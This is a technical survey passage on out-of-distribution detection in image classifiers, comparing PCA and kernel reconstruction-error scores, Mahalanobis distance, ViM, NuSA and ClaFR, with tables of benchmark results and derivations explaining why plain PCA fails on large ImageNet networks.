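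Features close to a network's output are not always Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the features just before the final linear layer of large ImageNet classifiers. If a class has Gaussian features with many dimensions, the feature vectors should have nearly equal lengths. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than that, and the distribution along individual directions had heavy tails. The features of DeiT3, another transformer, had similar tails, while those of a third, ViT-augreg, were close to Gaussian. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 31.3% with ViT-augreg and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

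Evidence that features curve more at inner layers is also weak. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured curvature in VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They passed 1,024 slightly altered copies of each image through the network and estimated how much the resulting patch of features curved. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average curvature was roughly 0.1 at most layers, then rose sharply after the penultimate layer to 3.0 at the logits. Penultimate features were therefore not markedly flatter than those at inner layers.

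This does not refute the argument for kernels, because the altered copies cover only a tiny neighborhood of each image, and a surface with slight curvature can still bend a long way across a whole class. The number of principal components can't show how curved the surface is either. Kaufman and Azencot compared this number with the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the features vary locally, and found that the gap between the two did not track curvature. So the fact that one ResNet-18 layer needed 239 out of 256 components is not evidence of a curved surface.

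### The Intel Labs experiments

In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues trained three convolutional networks: ResNet-20 on SVHN (0.27 million parameters), ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (11.2 million) and Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 (36.5 million). They took features from three layers spaced evenly along each network, plus a fourth in Wide-ResNet. Layer 0 is nearest the output. They call the higher-numbered layers, which are farther from the output, "deeper", although most other work uses that word for layers closer to the output.

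The linear score used PCA and the kernel score used kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel. Both were fitted to each class separately and tuned on Tiny ImageNet. The linear score had one setting to tune, the share of variance to keep, while the kernel score had two, the amount of dimensionality reduction and the kernel width. The extra setting may account for part of the kernel score's advantage.

The table gives the AUROC of FRE in percent, with the linear score before the arrow and the kernel score after it.

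| Trained on | OOD set | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 → 93.9 | 48.5 → 92.4 | 77.2 → 98.5 | |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.3 → 95.1 | 65.2 → 87.0 | 95.3 → 99.0 | |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 76.8 → 75.8 | 79.3 → 75.9 | 93.2 → 95.8 | 93.1 → 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 92.8 → 91.8 | 97.1 → 91.5 | 98.4 → 98.3 | 98.3 → 98.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.0 → 95.6 | 94.2 → 94.7 | 85.2 → 93.7 | |
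| SVHN | LSUN | 96.0 → 95.8 | 94.5 → 94.9 | 90.1 → 93.5 | |

The 2022 paper leaves out layer 0 of the CIFAR-100 network and renumbers the other three layers from 0. Therefore, its "layer 0" results for CIFAR-100, a fall from 79.3% to 75.9% on SVHN and from 97.1% to 91.5% on LSUN, appear above under layer 1.

The kernel score was higher than the linear score in ten of the 20 comparisons and lower in the rest. At layer 0 it was lower in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. At the layer farthest from the output it was higher in five of six. The CIFAR-100 network fits this pattern least well, because the kernel score did much worse than the linear score at layer 1 and almost the same at layer 3.

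The kernel's largest improvement was for CIFAR-10 against SVHN at layer 1, where it raised AUROC from 48.5% to 92.4%. The linear score was slightly worse than chance there, as a house number had a smaller error than a CIFAR-10 photograph slightly more than half the time. The improvement is less useful than it looks, because the ordinary softmax score reached 93.4% and linear FRE at layer 0 reached 96.7%. With the best layer for each score, the kernel's advantage over linear FRE was 1.8 points (98.5% against 96.7%).

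### Comparison with distance and likelihood scores

Ndiour and colleagues also computed the Mahalanobis score at each layer, after average pooling, and reported the best results they could obtain. For their likelihood score, they fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class's reduced embeddings, using both linear and kernel embeddings. The averages below are first over all 20 combinations of layer and OOD set, then over only the best layer in each of the six tests.

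| Score | Mean AUROC, all layers | Mean AUROC, best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, kernel embedding | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Likelihood, linear embedding | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Kernel FRE | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Linear FRE | 88.2% | 95.9% |

The softmax score averaged 88.7% over the six tests. The likelihood beat FRE in 15 of the 20 linear comparisons and 15 of the 20 kernel comparisons. The likelihood on kernel embeddings had the highest average, but the 2022 paper does not include it.

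These results weaken the case that inner layers need a nonlinear model. At layer 1 of the CIFAR-10 network, the likelihood on linear embeddings reached 88.8% against SVHN, where linear FRE scored 48.5%. Against LSUN at the same layer, the likelihood reached 86.0%, compared with 65.2% for linear FRE and 87.0% for kernel FRE. Linear PCA had kept most of the useful information, but that information was in the features' positions within the subspace, which FRE ignores. This is plausible for a layer where the principal subspace spans most of the dimensions, because the features of unfamiliar inputs then have few directions in which to deviate from it.

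The Gaussian kernel may help for the same reason. Common methods for finding a pre-image build it from the training features, so a feature far from all of them tends to get a large error even if it lies in the linear subspace. Kernel FRE can therefore beat linear FRE even when the data has no curvature.

The Mahalanobis score partly tests this explanation, because it uses both the residual and the position within the subspace. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached 86.4% at layer 1 and 94.6% at layer 2, six and four points below kernel FRE. Curvature could explain that gap, but so could the score's assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A linear score that combined FRE with the per-class likelihood would be a fairer comparison.

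### Fewer training images, and what the tests leave open

When Ndiour and colleagues fitted linear and kernel FRE to only 20% of the training images (about 100 per class for CIFAR-100), both usually lost less than one point of AUROC. Using fewer images is most valuable for the kernel score, because scoring a new feature then takes a fifth as many kernel calculations and each kernel matrix shrinks by a factor of 25.

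Ndiour and colleagues do not state in the main text which pre-image algorithm produced their results, but refer readers to Mika and colleagues for the subject. Different algorithms can give the same anomaly a large error or none, so this omission makes the kernel results hard to reproduce or interpret.

The experiments are also weak evidence for a claim that applies to any layer. They covered only three or four layers of small convolutional networks, on images of 32 × 32 pixels, and neither CIFAR network was given a near-OOD test, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

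The choice of network may matter as well as the layer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, half computed from the classifier's outputs and half from its penultimate features. They measured kernel reconstruction error on the penultimate features, where a kernel should be least necessary according to Ndiour and colleagues' argument. On fine-tuned vision transformers, it was still among the best scores for inputs at a middle distance from the training data, for three of four training datasets. On the convolutional network VGG-13, scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better. They also found that reconstruction scores were more competitive when neural collapse was weaker, so the degree of collapse may predict how well these scores do better than the layer's position does.

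Pretraining also affects which directions are useful for detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) splits the Mahalanobis score by principal direction for several pretrained transformers. One model, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, reached its lowest FPR95 mainly from the low-variance directions. Some models came close to their best result with only a few directions, while others needed most of them. A cutoff that suits one network's penultimate layer may therefore discard useful directions in another's.

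### Choosing a layer without OOD data

In the Intel Labs tests, kernel FRE worked best at layer 2 for both CIFAR networks and at layer 0 for the SVHN network. An operator does not know the best layer in advance. Later studies of layer choice mostly use confidence, energy or distance scores, so they give only indirect evidence about FRE.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) computed an energy score at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For images from new classes, the best layers tended to be near the output. For corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images, the early layers did well. At some layers, OOD images had lower energy than in-distribution images, which is the wrong direction, but the paper counts these layers as successes in its layer-by-layer results. An operator would need to know both which layer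 to use and whether high or low energy indicates an OOD image at that layer.

They then tested whether combining all the layers could avoid the need to choose one. For each image, they listed the energy at every layer and scored how unusual the list was with three standard methods, including the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder.

| Score | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
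| Energy at the output | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Energy at the best hidden layer, chosen with OOD data | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| All layers, nearest neighbors | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.77% | 86.24% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53% | 87.59% |

Every combination of layers did worse on average than the output alone. The Mahalanobis version raised AUROC on SVHN from 91.79% to 94.25% but lowered it on Places from 89.25% to 63.73%. Hidden layers hold useful information, but simple aggregation did not recover it reliably.

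An alternative is to learn a weight for each layer. Ndiour and colleagues suggested training a logistic regression on the per-layer scores with an auxiliary OOD dataset, but did not test this. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) rejects a similar combination of Mahalanobis scores because it needs OOD examples, and these can bias the detector toward the kind of anomaly they represent.

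### Combining layers in transformers

*Mysteries of the Deep* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested individual layers of seven families of pretrained image models, mostly transformers, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The final layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging its score with those of a few earlier layers helped some models, especially CLIP, which is trained to match images with text and whose score is the probability of the class name that best matches the image. Averaging made little difference for supervised transformers. De la Jara and colleagues think this is because neighboring layers hold more similar information in those models than in CLIP.

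The layer-selection method needs only in-distribution images. For each candidate group of layers, it averages the layers' scores and builds a histogram of the averages. It then chooses the group whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, this reduced average FPR95 over the four standard ImageNet OOD sets from 42.27% to 30.70%, although FPR95 on SUN rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. With the larger ViT-L/14, the average barely changed (37.16% to 37.09%).

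Low entropy is only a proxy for good detection, and it can be unstable. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medical versions of CLIP. Early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue and middle layers for brain scans. On the brain scans, changing the number of histogram bins lowered AUROC by as much as 19.3 points. Averaging the entropy over five bin counts made the choice of layer more stable, but the choice could still be poor. With one model, near-OOD AUROC was higher than the final layer's on brain scans (97.3% against 90.4%) but lower on tissue images (36.4% against 52.7%).

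*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) uses how features change between layers to detect OOD inputs. It subtracts the class mean from the feature at each layer and trains a small network to predict the remainder at the next layer. At test time, the classifier's final feature determines which class mean to use. Large prediction errors suggest that the image's features are changing in an unusual way from layer to layer. The method removes the part of this evidence that a final-layer score already predicts, then adds the rest to that score with a fixed weight. It needs labeled training data but no OOD examples.

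The tests covered 38 pretrained models and five benchmarks, one of which, MNIST, was too easy to show a difference. On the other four, adding the path evidence to a Mahalanobis score on length-normalized features lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.33 points on average. It helped in all 76 CIFAR comparisons but in only 55 of 76 on ImageNet, where the method remained weak on the hardest near-OOD sets. The benefit also varied between similar networks. For two transformers with 12 blocks each, adding the path evidence reduced the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbor score by 20.95 and 10.49 points, but for Swin-B it made that score slightly worse. The average gain was smaller, at 2.69 points, for a Mahalanobis score that already pools several layers, probably because pooling captures some of the same information.

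## Why plain PCA fails on large image classifiers, and linear repairs

In the Intel Labs tests, which used small images, the linear score reached an AUROC of 96.7% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN at the layer nearest the output. The same score can fail almost completely on a large classifier. Fang and colleagues applied plain PCA to the 2,048-dimensional penultimate-layer features of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The softmax results come from the same benchmark, and all figures are percentages.

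| | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA, AUROC | 52.0 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 57.5 |
| Plain PCA, FPR95 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 |
| Softmax, AUROC | 87.7 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |

On SUN and Places, plain PCA did worse than guessing, because a scene photograph had a smaller reconstruction error than an ImageNet image more than half the time. Flaws in the test sets don't fully explain this. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that many SUN and Places images are indistinguishable from ImageNet images, but these would pull AUROC toward 50%, not below it, and softmax reached about 80% on the same sets.

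Fang and colleagues fitted one subspace to all 1,000 classes, so this result does not cover the per-class subspaces that Ndiour and colleagues used.

### The error as length times sine

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the failure with a right triangle. Its longest side is the centered feature $z-\mu$. The other two sides are the projection of $z-\mu$ onto the principal subspace and the residual. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centered feature and the subspace, the residual is the side opposite $\theta$, so

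$$\mathrm{FRE}(z) = \lVert z-\mu\rVert \,\sin\theta$$

A feature can therefore point well away from the subspace and still have a small error if it is short. Suppose a familiar feature has a centered length of 20 and an angle of 30° to the subspace. Its error is 20 × 0.5 = 10. An OOD feature with a centered length of 12.5 and an angle of 53.1° has an error of 12.5 × 0.8 = 10. The detector gives both the same score, although the residual accounts for 64% of the OOD feature's squared length and only 25% of the familiar one's.

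Guan and colleagues measured angles and lengths on a ResNet50, using a 256-dimensional subspace. On all four OOD sets, the angles tended to be larger than for ImageNet images, as expected for features not used in the fit, but the centered lengths tended to be smaller. The two differences offset each other, and the error distributions for OOD and ImageNet images overlapped heavily.

Detection fails here because the OOD feature lies too close to the mean. Its projection onto the subspace has length 7.5, compared with 17.3 for the familiar feature. In the earlier example, detection failed because the feature (30, 1, 0.1) lay too far out along the subspace.

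A Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean would not help, because it rates inputs closer to the mean as more likely to be in-distribution. The usual Mahalanobis score measures distance from class means instead, but its AUROC on this benchmark follows nearly the same pattern as plain PCA's: 52.7% on iNaturalist, 42.4% on SUN, 41.8% on Places and 85.0% on Textures.

### How much shorter OOD features are

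To support the claim about lengths, Guan and colleagues estimated the average squared centered length for each dataset. ReLU outputs can't be negative and have a long tail of high values, so they modeled each entry of the feature with a skewed version of the normal distribution. In this model, a setting $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1 controls the skew, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\left(3-\tfrac{8}{\pi}\right)\epsilon^2\right)$$

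The variance is $\sigma^2$ without skew and $1.45\sigma^2$ with the maximum skew. Guan and colleagues used the smaller value for ImageNet and the larger one for the OOD sets, which gives a lower bound for familiar features and upper bounds for OOD features:

| Dataset | Average squared centered length |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | at least 393.22 |
| iNaturalist | at most 370.03 |
| SUN | at most 335.06 |
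| Places | at most 333.76 |
| Textures | at most 388.19 |

The skew model is unnecessary because the plain average of the squared lengths is a valid estimate whatever the shape of the distribution. Guan and colleagues also substitute the measured standard deviation for $\sigma$. That measurement already reflects any skew, so the factor of 1.45 inflates the OOD figures. Their conclusion that OOD features are shorter on average still stands, because the mistake makes those features look longer than they are.

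Removing the factor puts the true average for SUN between 231 and 335, or a typical length of 15.2 to 18.3, compared with 19.8 for ImageNet. This gap is smaller than the one in the example above, but it can still hide a difference in angle. Guan and colleagues chose a subspace that preserves about 90% of the familiar features' signal. If that means 90% of the variance, a familiar feature typically lies at about 18° to the subspace, and a SUN feature would have the same error at 20° to 24°.

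Plain PCA did worst on SUN and Places, the two sets with the shortest features. Length explains much less of the good result on Textures. The bounds for Textures and iNaturalist differ by 5%, but AUROC differs by 36 points, so the features of texture images must also lie at much wider angles to the subspace. Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in BiT, another large convolutional network, where the average residual was 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist.

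Guan and colleagues leave open why OOD features vary less than familiar ones.

### Dividing by the feature's length

Their repair divides the error by the length of the feature:

$$r(z) = \frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

This ratio divides by the feature's distance from the origin rather than from the mean, so it is not exactly the sine of the angle. For example, a feature with an error of 10 and a centered length of 20 has a sine of 0.5, but if it lies 25 units from the origin, $r$ is 0.4. For a feature close to the origin, $r$ can also become much larger than 1, the maximum value of a sine.

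Guan and colleagues chose this divisor because earlier work had found that familiar features have greater uncentered length, which they confirmed on all four OOD sets. Dividing by this length raises the scores of short features. Their main comparisons don't show which divisor works better because they leave out the exact sine.

On its own, the ratio was smaller for familiar images than for each OOD set, as it should be. But Guan and colleagues describe the separation as "still weak" and show it only in histograms, without an AUROC. They recommend the ratio as an addition to another score. With the energy $E(x)$, the combination is

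$$D(x) = -\bigl(1-r(z)\bigr)\,E(x)$$

A higher score means a more familiar input. If two images both have a negative energy of 15 but their ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, their scores are 12 and 9. Multiplying the two quantities avoids choosing a weight for each.

They also combined the ratio with ReAct, which caps unusually large entries of the penultimate feature before computing the energy. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet50.

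| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| Energy with the ratio | 91.09 | 87.55 | 84.00 | 92.59 | 88.81 |
| ReAct | 96.22 | 94.20 | 91.58 | 89.80 | 92.95 |
| ReAct with the ratio | 97.97 | 95.80 | 93.39 | 95.95 | 95.78 |

The ratio improved both scores on every set, and with ReAct it lowered average FPR95 from 31.43% to 18.66%. But more than half of the average AUROC gain came from Textures, the one set on which plain PCA already worked. ReAct also accounts for much of the best result, since ReAct without the ratio did better than energy with the ratio.

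The gains were less consistent on other networks. With MobileNet, a smaller ImageNet classifier, the ratio raised ReAct's average AUROC from 88.75% to 91.65%. But when Guan and colleagues added it to BATS, which limits features to a typical range, AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 91.50% to 90.86%. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 68.13% to 57.21%. On one trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 24.71% to 25.19%, although AUROC improved.

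The method is not very sensitive to the size of the subspace. Results declined slowly as Guan and colleagues kept fewer components and were still good with only 70% of the signal.

### The centering explanation

In 2024, Fang and colleagues suggested that plain PCA fails because no linear subspace separates familiar features from OOD ones. An extended version of that work gives a more specific reason. If OOD features differ in length from familiar ones, their mean differs too. Subtracting the familiar mean then leaves the OOD features off-center, which Fang and colleagues argue makes their projections misleading.

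This explanation has a problem. Let $Q = I-UU^\top$ be the projection onto the residual subspace, and let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the means of the familiar and OOD features. Averaged over OOD features,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Q(z-\mu_{\text{in}})\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert Q(z-\mu_{\text{out}})\rVert^2 + \lVert Q(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})\rVert^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the average squared error of OOD features can't be lower when they are centered on the familiar mean than when they are centered on their own. Short OOD features can explain why OOD errors are too small, but a gap between the means can't by itself, because it raises the error, which should make OOD features easier to detect.

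Fang and colleagues support their explanation with an experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using LSUN and Places365 as the OOD data. Rescaling every feature vector to length one brought the in-distribution and OOD means closer together and made the reconstruction errors easier to separate. But rescaling also removes the differences in length that Guan and colleagues blame, so the experiment fits both explanations.

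Both explanations attribute PCA's failure to feature vectors having unequal lengths, so they lead to similar practical advice. Guan and colleagues correct for length after computing the reconstruction error, while Fang and colleagues rescale the features before fitting the subspace.

### The residual in ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching) also combines a PCA residual with the energy, but it adds the two and does not divide by length. It measures features from a different origin as well. If the final layer computes the logits as $W^\top z+b$, ViM moves the origin to

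$$o = -(W^\top)^+ b$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. With features measured from $o$, the logits become $W^\top(z-o)$ and the constant $b$ disappears. The principal subspace then passes through $o$ instead of the feature mean, and its directions are those in which the training features lie farthest from $o$ on average. Earlier, this kind of uncentered fit chose the wrong direction when it could keep only one. ViM keeps 1,000 directions for features with more than 1,500 numbers and 512 for shorter ones, so using one of them to represent the mean costs little.

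The length of the residual, $\rho(z)$, becomes the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class:

$$\ell_0 = \alpha\,\rho(z), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average largest logit}}{\text{average residual length}}$$

Both averages come from training images. The factor $\alpha$ is needed because softmax is sensitive to scale, and a residual much smaller than the largest logit would have almost no effect. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class, which ranks inputs in the same order as

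$$\alpha\,\rho(z) + E(x)$$

Suppose the average largest logit is 15 and the average residual is 5, so $\alpha = 3$. For an input with a residual of 5 and an energy of −15, the sum of the scaled residual and the energy is 3 × 5 − 15 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. Raising either the residual to 6 or the energy to −12 increases the sum to 3 and the probability to 95%.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested BiT on Textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. OpenImage-O has 17,632 photographs screened by people, and ImageNet-O contains images chosen because they fool OOD detectors. The figures are AUROC in percent.

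| Score on BiT | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| Residual alone | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

The combination beat both of its components on all four datasets. Its advantage over other detectors disappeared on iNaturalist, which has the smallest residuals. ReAct reached 91.45% there.

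Across six networks, the residual alone averaged between 84.1% and 92.9%, compared with 57.5% for plain PCA on ResNet50. On iNaturalist, the residual reached 76.8% with BiT and 86.1% with RepVGG, another convolutional network, while plain PCA reached 52.0%, so the choice of OOD sets can't explain the whole gap. The networks, the origin and the number of components also differ, and no experiment here separates their effects.

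Results for ViM on ResNet50 suggest that the new origin is not enough. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, ViM's average AUROC was 85.83%, slightly lower than that of energy alone. ViM did better than energy on Textures (96.74% against 85.99%) but worse on the other three sets, with the largest drop on Places, from 82.86% to 77.80%. Combining the ratio $r$ with the same energy score improved AUROC on all four sets. This is the pattern to expect if differences in length still distort ViM's residual on this network.

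The residual can also degrade other scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discard it by replacing each feature with its pre-image $\hat z$ before computing an existing score. Using one subspace for all classes broadly improved scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the subspace of the predicted class worked better.

### Subspaces from the classifier's weights

A detector can also take its subspace from the final layer's weights, without fitting anything to training features. The final layer of an ImageNet ResNet50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so its weights have a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions, within which changes to the features do not affect the logits. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that earlier layers also have null spaces if they reduce the number of dimensions.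 In one demonstration, they added strong null-space noise to an image, and the network could not distinguish the result from the original.

Their score, NuSA, measures how much of a feature lies outside the null space. If $P_W$ projects onto the span of the weight vectors,

$$\mathrm{NuSA}(z) = \frac{\lVert P_W z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the feature and that span, so a low value suggests an OOD input. Dividing by the feature's length keeps short features from automatically appearing in-distribution.

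Cook and colleagues add the ratio to the training loss, so the original method is not post-hoc. The extra term pushes features toward the null space, while the classification loss preserves the information needed to recognize the known classes. They tested a small network on features from a Wide-ResNet, treating some CIFAR-10 classes as known and the rest as outliers. With five known classes, NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but not nearest neighbors. The Wide-ResNet had been trained on all ten classes, so its features already distinguished the classes treated as outliers, and detecting truly new classes could be harder.

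Wang, Li and colleagues computed the ratio on BiT without retraining the network. The ratio reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, compared with 97.66% for the residual from a subspace fitted to training features. The residual also did better on iNaturalist.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep only the strongest directions of the weights. Their method, ClaFR, applies singular value decomposition to the weight matrix and keeps the leading directions $U_M$ that account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. It rescales the feature to length one and scores it by the length of its projection:

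$$S(z) = \left\lVert U_M^\top \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}\right\rVert$$

For features of length one, the squared reconstruction error is $1-S^2$, where $S$ is the projection length, so ranking inputs by error reverses their ranking by projection length. Without rescaling, the two scores can disagree. The two features in the triangle example have the same error of 10, but their projections have lengths of 17.3 and 7.5. This matters when reproducing the method because the published pseudocode computes the rescaled feature but uses the original one in its last line. If ClaFR kept every direction of the weights, its score would equal the NuSA ratio.

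Neural collapse is a possible reason why weights could replace training data. In a fully collapsed classifier, the weight vectors line up with the centered class means, so the two sets span the same subspace. The match should be worse when collapse is incomplete.

ClaFR averaged an AUROC of about 89% with a ResNet-50 on five OOD sets, ahead of the ten methods it was compared with. This figure is not comparable with those of Guan and colleagues, because Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and added ImageNet-O to the tests. Both papers report results for MobileNet, but their AUROCs for plain energy on the same four sets differ by 2.5 to 4.5 points, so the test conditions differ there too.

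### Which methods need training data

| Method | Source of the subspace | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA error | training features | images, no labels |
| Error divided by length | training features | images, no labels |
| ViM | training features, with an origin from the weights | images, no labels |
| NuSA, original | weights | labeled images, to train the network with the extra loss |
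| NuSA ratio, post-hoc | weights | none |
| ClaFR | weights | none |

ViM does not need the full training set. Wang, Li and colleagues used 200,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images to estimate the subspace.

The methods that need no training data are useful when privacy rules or licenses keep the training images from the classifier's operator. The operator still needs familiar images to set the threshold, but these can be collected after deployment. If a developer retrains the classifier or adds classes, the operator can recompute the ClaFR subspace from the new weights alone but must set the threshold again.

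## Kernels chosen for out-of-distribution detection

Fang and colleagues' 2024 detector rescales features to length one before fitting PCA, and one version also applies a nonlinear mapping. They derived both steps from Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector, which works on ImageNet classifiers where plain PCA fails.

### From nearest neighbors to two kernels

The nearest-neighbor detector divides each feature by its length, then measures Euclidean distances to the stored training features. Sun and colleagues found that detection gets notably worse without the division. Fang and colleagues turned each operation into a kernel.

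Dividing by length maps a feature $z$ to $z/\lVert z\rVert$. The inner product of two features mapped this way is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$k_{\cos}(z,z') = \frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert} = \cos\theta$$

Kernel PCA with this cosine kernel is ordinary PCA on features scaled to length one, so a feature's reconstruction error depends only on its direction.

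To use distances as well, Fang and colleagues apply a Gaussian kernel to the rescaled features. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the combined cosine-Gaussian kernel is

$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert^2\right) = \exp\bigl(-2\gamma(1-\cos\theta)\bigr)$$

In the earlier notation, $\gamma$ equals $1/\sigma^2$, so a larger $\gamma$ means a narrower kernel. Both kernels depend only on the angle between two feature vectors, but the cosine-Gaussian kernel falls off faster as the angle grows. With $\gamma=5$, for example, features 60° apart have a cosine of 0.5 but a cosine-Gaussian value of 0.007.

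### Computing the error in the mapped space

Both detectors use the same algorithm, with a mapping $\Phi$ that turns each feature into an explicit list of $M$ numbers:

1. Map every training feature $z_i$ to $\Phi(z_i)$.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_\Phi$ and the covariance matrix of the mapped features.
3. Put the $q$ leading eigenvectors of that matrix into the columns of $U$.
4. Score a new feature by its distance from the fitted subspace:

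$$e(z) = \left\lVert (I-UU^\top)(\Phi(z)-\mu_\Phi)\right\rVert$$

This is the linear reconstruction error applied to $\Phi(z)$ instead of $z$. The reconstruction $\mu_\Phi+UU^\top(\Phi(z)-\mu_\Phi)$ is a list of $M$ numbers, like $\Phi(z)$, so the detector can subtract one from the other directly. It doesn't need a pre-image, which is a feature in the layer's own space that $\Phi$ maps to the reconstruction.

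Hoffmann's formula for the kernel-space error needs no pre-image either, so the main advantage of an explicit mapping is that it takes less memory and computation. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, so the full kernel matrix would have 1.6 trillion entries and take up about 6.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. With $M=4{,}096$, the covariance matrix has only 17 million entries.

An operator who wants a heat map still needs a pre-image. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, derive one without a search. Their method adds a weighted sum of the centered training features to the mean feature, using weights that kernel PCA has already computed. With a linear kernel, it gives the same reconstruction as ordinary PCA, and they extend it to the random mapping described next. However, the method still misses the anomaly at the origin in the circle example.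 With a Gaussian kernel, the origin has a coordinate of zero along every component, so its pre-image is the mean of the data, which is the origin itself, and the pre-image error is again zero.

### Random Fourier features

The cosine kernel has an exact mapping, but the mapping for a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions. Fang and colleagues approximate it with random Fourier features:

$$\phi(z) = \sqrt{\frac2M}\,\bigl[\cos(\omega_1\cdot z+u_1),\;\dots,\;\cos(\omega_M\cdot z+u_M)\bigr]$$

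Each $\omega_i$ is a random vector whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\gamma}$. Each $u_i$ is a random shift between 0 and $2\pi$. The full mapping for the cosine-Gaussian kernel rescales the feature and then applies $\phi$.

The approximation works because of a trigonometric identity:

$$2\cos(\omega\cdot z+u)\cos(\omega\cdot z'+u) = \cos\bigl(\omega\cdot(z-z')\bigr)+\cos\bigl(\omega\cdot(z+z')+2u\bigr)$$

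The last term averages to zero over the random shifts. The remaining term averages over the random directions to $\exp(-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2)$, which is the Gaussian kernel. The inner product $\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')$ is therefore an average of $M$ random estimates of the kernel value.

Two rescaled features at right angles have a squared distance of 2, so with $\gamma=1$ the exact kernel value is $e^{-2}=0.135$. With 4,096 random directions, the estimate typically differs from this by about 0.015.

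Fang and colleagues used twice as many random directions as the layer has dimensions on ImageNet, and four times as many on CIFAR-10. More directions improved detection but required more computation. *SLE-FNO* (2026), a study of networks for physical simulation, uses the same combination of rescaling, random features and PCA, so the method is not limited to image classifiers.

### Cost compared with nearest neighbors

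Fang and colleagues timed how long each detector takes to score one image, using the 2,048-dimensional features of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The times exclude computing the features.

| Detector | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Cosine PCA | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| Cosine-Gaussian PCA, 2024 figures | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| Cosine-Gaussian PCA, extended version | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |

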